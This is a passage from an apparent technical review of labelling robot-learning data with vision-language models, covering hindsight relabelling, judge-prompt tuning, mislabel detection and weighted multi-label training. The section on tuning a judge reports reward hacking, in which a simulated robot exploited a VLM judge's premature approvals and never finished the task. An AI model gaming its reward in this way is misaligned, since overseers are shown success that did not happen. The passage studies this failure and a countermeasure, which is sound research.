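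On simulated tasks whose instructions differed from those in the demonstrations, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. Xu and colleagues then tested it on a real arm, which had learned nine tasks from demonstrations but always failed to put the green container in the bowl. After 160 training attempts, its success rate rose from 0% to 56%, while GRPO alone reached 22%. A person supplied the rewards for the original command in both cases. Before this training, the policy often grasped the tape whatever the instruction, and with the new labels the robot could learn what "tape" means from those attempts. Each result comes from a single training run. The listed settings suggest 32 attempts per evaluation, which would mean 18 successes against 7.

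Two further experiments show that the labels had to be right. In one, random rewards for the relabelled groups brought little benefit, so the gain did not come merely from giving the algorithm some variation. In the other, the microwave test mentioned earlier, the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups and changed nothing else, and success fell from 94% to 0%.

The checks still miss some errors. In one published example, the command was "put the wine bottle in the bowl" and the VLM wrote "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". The contact check cannot catch this, because the robot may well have touched the bottle. The second query might not catch it either, since the same VLM answers it. The researchers measured how well the robot learned rather than how many labels were correct, so the results do not show how often such mistakes got through.

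The labels state outcomes, and the robot's command is already known, so the results are not evidence that a VLM can infer a person's intent. They also may not carry over to behaviour cloning. During reinforcement learning, correct rewards for the original command still guide the robot, and a limit on the influence of the relabelled attempts reduces the damage from bad labels. Xu and colleagues also adapted an earlier method that makes the robot imitate its relabelled attempts. By the twentieth training step, this method had a success rate of 1.5% on one set of tasks, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. Even a correctly labelled attempt by a weak policy may be a poor movement to copy.

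### Tuning a judge against false approvals

An agent trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a VLM's verdicts as the only reward. The VLM often reported success too early, and the robot learned to collect the resulting rewards and never completed the task.

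This does not always happen. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP to reward agents in a simulated house and on an emulated phone. The agent received a reward when the image's match to its goal, relative to a list of other goals, passed a threshold. The true success rate rose along with CLIP's rewards, and the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. A filter for finished recordings is less exposed to reward hacking because the people recorded were not trying to satisfy the filter.

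To reduce false approvals, Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward, which rewrites the judge's instructions before the robot starts training. It needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A program cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second VLM receives examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new prompt $q$, which the program keeps if it improves the score

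$$\hat O(q)=\text{TNR}(q)+0.01\,\text{TPR}(q).$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. TPR has a small weight, so the score prioritises avoiding false approvals. The table applies the score to a task in which a robot must pick up and place a can.

| Prompt | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted | Score |
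|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% | 0.749 |
| Tuned | 68.8% | 0% | 1.007 |
| One that always produces "no" | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.010 |

A prompt that always produces "no" scores almost as well as the tuned one, and once the search finds such a prompt, it rarely moves on to a better one. The researchers therefore ran the search several times, from different starting points and with different VLMs, and kept the best result.

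The program tuned and scored the prompt on the same clips, so 0% is probably too optimistic for new recordings. The robots' performance is better evidence. Demo2Reward improved learning over the original prompts on most simulated tasks. A real arm learning to put a lid on a pot did about as well with Demo2Reward as with correct rewards and, after about 100 episodes, about 20 points better than with the untuned judge. That test covered one task and three training runs.

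A developer could tune a judge of hindsight labels in the same way, but each task would need its own demonstrations. That is practical for a household robot with 50 common tasks, but not for a labeller that can write any sentence. The tuned wording should also stay out of the dataset. One tuned prompt described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM identified it as red. This wording helped the VLM judge the task, but a robot trained on it as a label would learn the wrong colour.

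Even a judge with no false approvals can distort a dataset through the successful recordings it rejects. Rejecting 31% of them at random would leave the same range of behaviour, but if most of the rejected recordings show a hand blocking the camera, the policy will be trained on few such grasps. Abstention by the labeller has the same effect, so developers should compare the recordings they drop with the ones they keep.

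### Comparing similar recordings

If a recording labelled "pick up the bottle" resembles many recordings labelled "pick up the cup", its label is probably wrong. Holk and colleagues use this idea to find wrong instructions in existing robot datasets, without using a VLM to judge them. Their method treats data from the head camera, the wrist camera and the robot's movements separately. A neural network turns each recording into a vector, so that similar recordings should have vectors that are close together.

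For each source $m$, the method estimates the probability of every task label $y$ in two ways. The first estimate, $p_m^{\text{near}}$, is based on the labels of the 30 nearest recordings, with closer ones counting for more. The second, $p_m^{\text{proto}}$, depends on how close the recording is to each label's prototype, the average vector of all recordings with that label. The method combines the two by averaging their logarithms, so a label needs support from both:

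$$\log p_m(y)=\tfrac12\log p_m^{\text{near}}(y)+\tfrac12\log p_m^{\text{proto}}(y)+\text{const}.$$

It then gives each source a weight $r_m$ that depends on how definite its estimate is:

$$r_m=1-\frac{H(p_m)}{\log C},\qquad \log p(y)=\sum_m r_m\log p_m(y)+\text{const}.$$

$H$ is the entropy and $C$ is the number of task labels. With three possible labels, a camera whose estimate is 80%, 10% and 10% has a weight of 0.42. If the arm blocks another camera, whose estimate is 30%, 40% and 30%, that camera's weight is only 0.01, so it hardly affects the result. If the most probable label differs from the one in the dataset, the method flags the recording and proposes the most probable label as a correction.

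To test the method, Holk and colleagues gave wrong labels to 30% of the recordings in LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks described earlier. In one version, they changed labels mainly on recordings that resembled another task. In the other, they imitated systematic errors by grouping each task's recordings into five clusters and changing a fraction of the labels in one cluster. They then removed the recordings the method flagged and trained new policies.

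| LIBERO tasks | Detection F1, similar tasks | Detection F1, clustered errors | Success without filtering | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 91.9 | 90.2 | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| Spatial | 99.6 | 95.5 | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| Object | 100.0 | 98.6 | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 88.9 | 99.0 | 51.0% | 51.2% |

The new method detected wrong labels more accurately overall than three other methods, one of which adapted the CLIP-based scoring of Xiao and colleagues. On the Goal tasks, that adaptation's F1 scores were only 71.6 and 68.5. Whenever the new method correctly flagged a wrong label in LIBERO, its proposed correction was also right. But the researchers chose which labels to change using the same kind of video vectors that the methods used for detection, and a real labeller's mistakes may not follow those vectors as closely.

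Better labels clearly improved the policy only on the Goal tasks. The gain on the Spatial tasks is within the uncertainty from three training runs, and on the Object tasks the policy can probably infer the task from the scene without the instruction.

A counterfactual test supports this explanation. The researchers kept the Object scenes but asked for a different object from the one the robot usually picked up there. Without filtering, the policy grasped the requested object in 28.3% of attempts and the usual one in 40.3%. With filtering, it grasped the requested object in 41.4% and the usual one in 14.3%. The policy had become better at following instructions, which the ordinary test did not show. Success at the whole task rose from 15.0% to 30.9%, although a standard method for finding label errors did about as well, at 30.8%.

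Removing a wrongly labelled recording also removes a usable demonstration, so Holk and colleagues compared removal with replacing the wrong label on a real robot. They had changed 30% of the labels at random in a set of 1,260 demonstrations involving a mug and a sheet of paper.

| Training data | Success on all tasks (80 attempts) | Success at placing the object (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels left in | 73.8% | 50% |
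| Flagged recordings removed | 78.8% | 40% |
| Flagged recordings relabelled | 90.0% | 65% |

The differences in placing the object amount to only a few attempts. On a second real-robot dataset, relabelling with the new method raised success from 62.5% to 77.5%, while relabelling with the standard method brought no improvement. The new method proposed the right correction 97.9% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the standard one. Replacing labels is therefore the better choice when the corrections are reliable and the movements are worth copying.

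The method requires a fixed list of tasks and several recordings of each. Free-text labels often don't meet this condition. After a VLM reworded the instructions for *MolmoAct2*, there was about one distinct label for every two recordings, so most labels would have few recordings to compare. Holk and colleagues suggest that a future version could group sentences with similar meanings.

For the method to work, most labels also have to be correct. Suppose 30% of the labels in a group of similar recordings are wrong at random, and the errors all name the same other task. The chance that most of a recording's 30 neighbours are mislabelled is 0.6%. If 60% of the labels are wrong, the chance is 82%, and the method will usually flag the correct labels and propose the wrong one. If a VLM mislabels every cup in a dim room, the neighbours of those recordings will all have the same mistake. The test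 with clustered errors was milder than this, because the researchers changed only a fraction of the labels in each chosen cluster.

The method could damage correct records of intent. In the earlier kitchen example, suppose the recordings for all three goals look identical and their labels are the commands people received. About 57% would be labelled "throw away a can", so the method would tend to flag the other 43% and give them that label too. The method suits datasets in which recordings of different tasks look different.

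### Keeping several labels

If a recording fits several instructions, a dataset can store all of them with weights. Behaviour cloning then uses the objective

$$\max_\theta\sum_\tau\sum_\ell w_{\tau\ell}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell),$$

where $w_{\tau\ell}$ is the weight of label $\ell$ for recording $\tau$. Wang and colleagues use a simple version of this when they keep up to 12 instructions for one route. Xu and colleagues likewise describe a robot's attempt as evidence for several goals, since it may demonstrate more than one of them.

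Weighting each intent by its probability can teach a policy to stop before a task is finished. For the kitchen recordings, the weights would be 57% for "throw away a can", 29% for "remove the left can" and 14% for "clear the table". 1,000 such recordings would then count as 143 demonstrations of clearing the table by removing one can. If the dataset also had 143 complete demonstrations of that task, the policy would learn to stop after the first can half the time.

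In policy training, a label's weight should reflect how well the recording demonstrates that instruction. "Throw away a can" and "remove the left can" could both have a weight of 1, because the recording demonstrates each of them well. "Clear the table" should have a weight of 0, even though it may have been what the person wanted. The weights need not add up to 1, because the labels are not competing explanations.

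The probabilities of intent belong in a separate field, where they do have to add up to one. That field also needs an entry for goals that nobody listed. A developer who can keep only one intent can leave the field blank when the highest probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the kitchen recordings would have no intent label, while the laboratory recordings would get "remove the left can" at 79%. The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, which a developer can test on recordings with known commands. Among labels with a stated probability of about 80%, roughly four in five should match the command.
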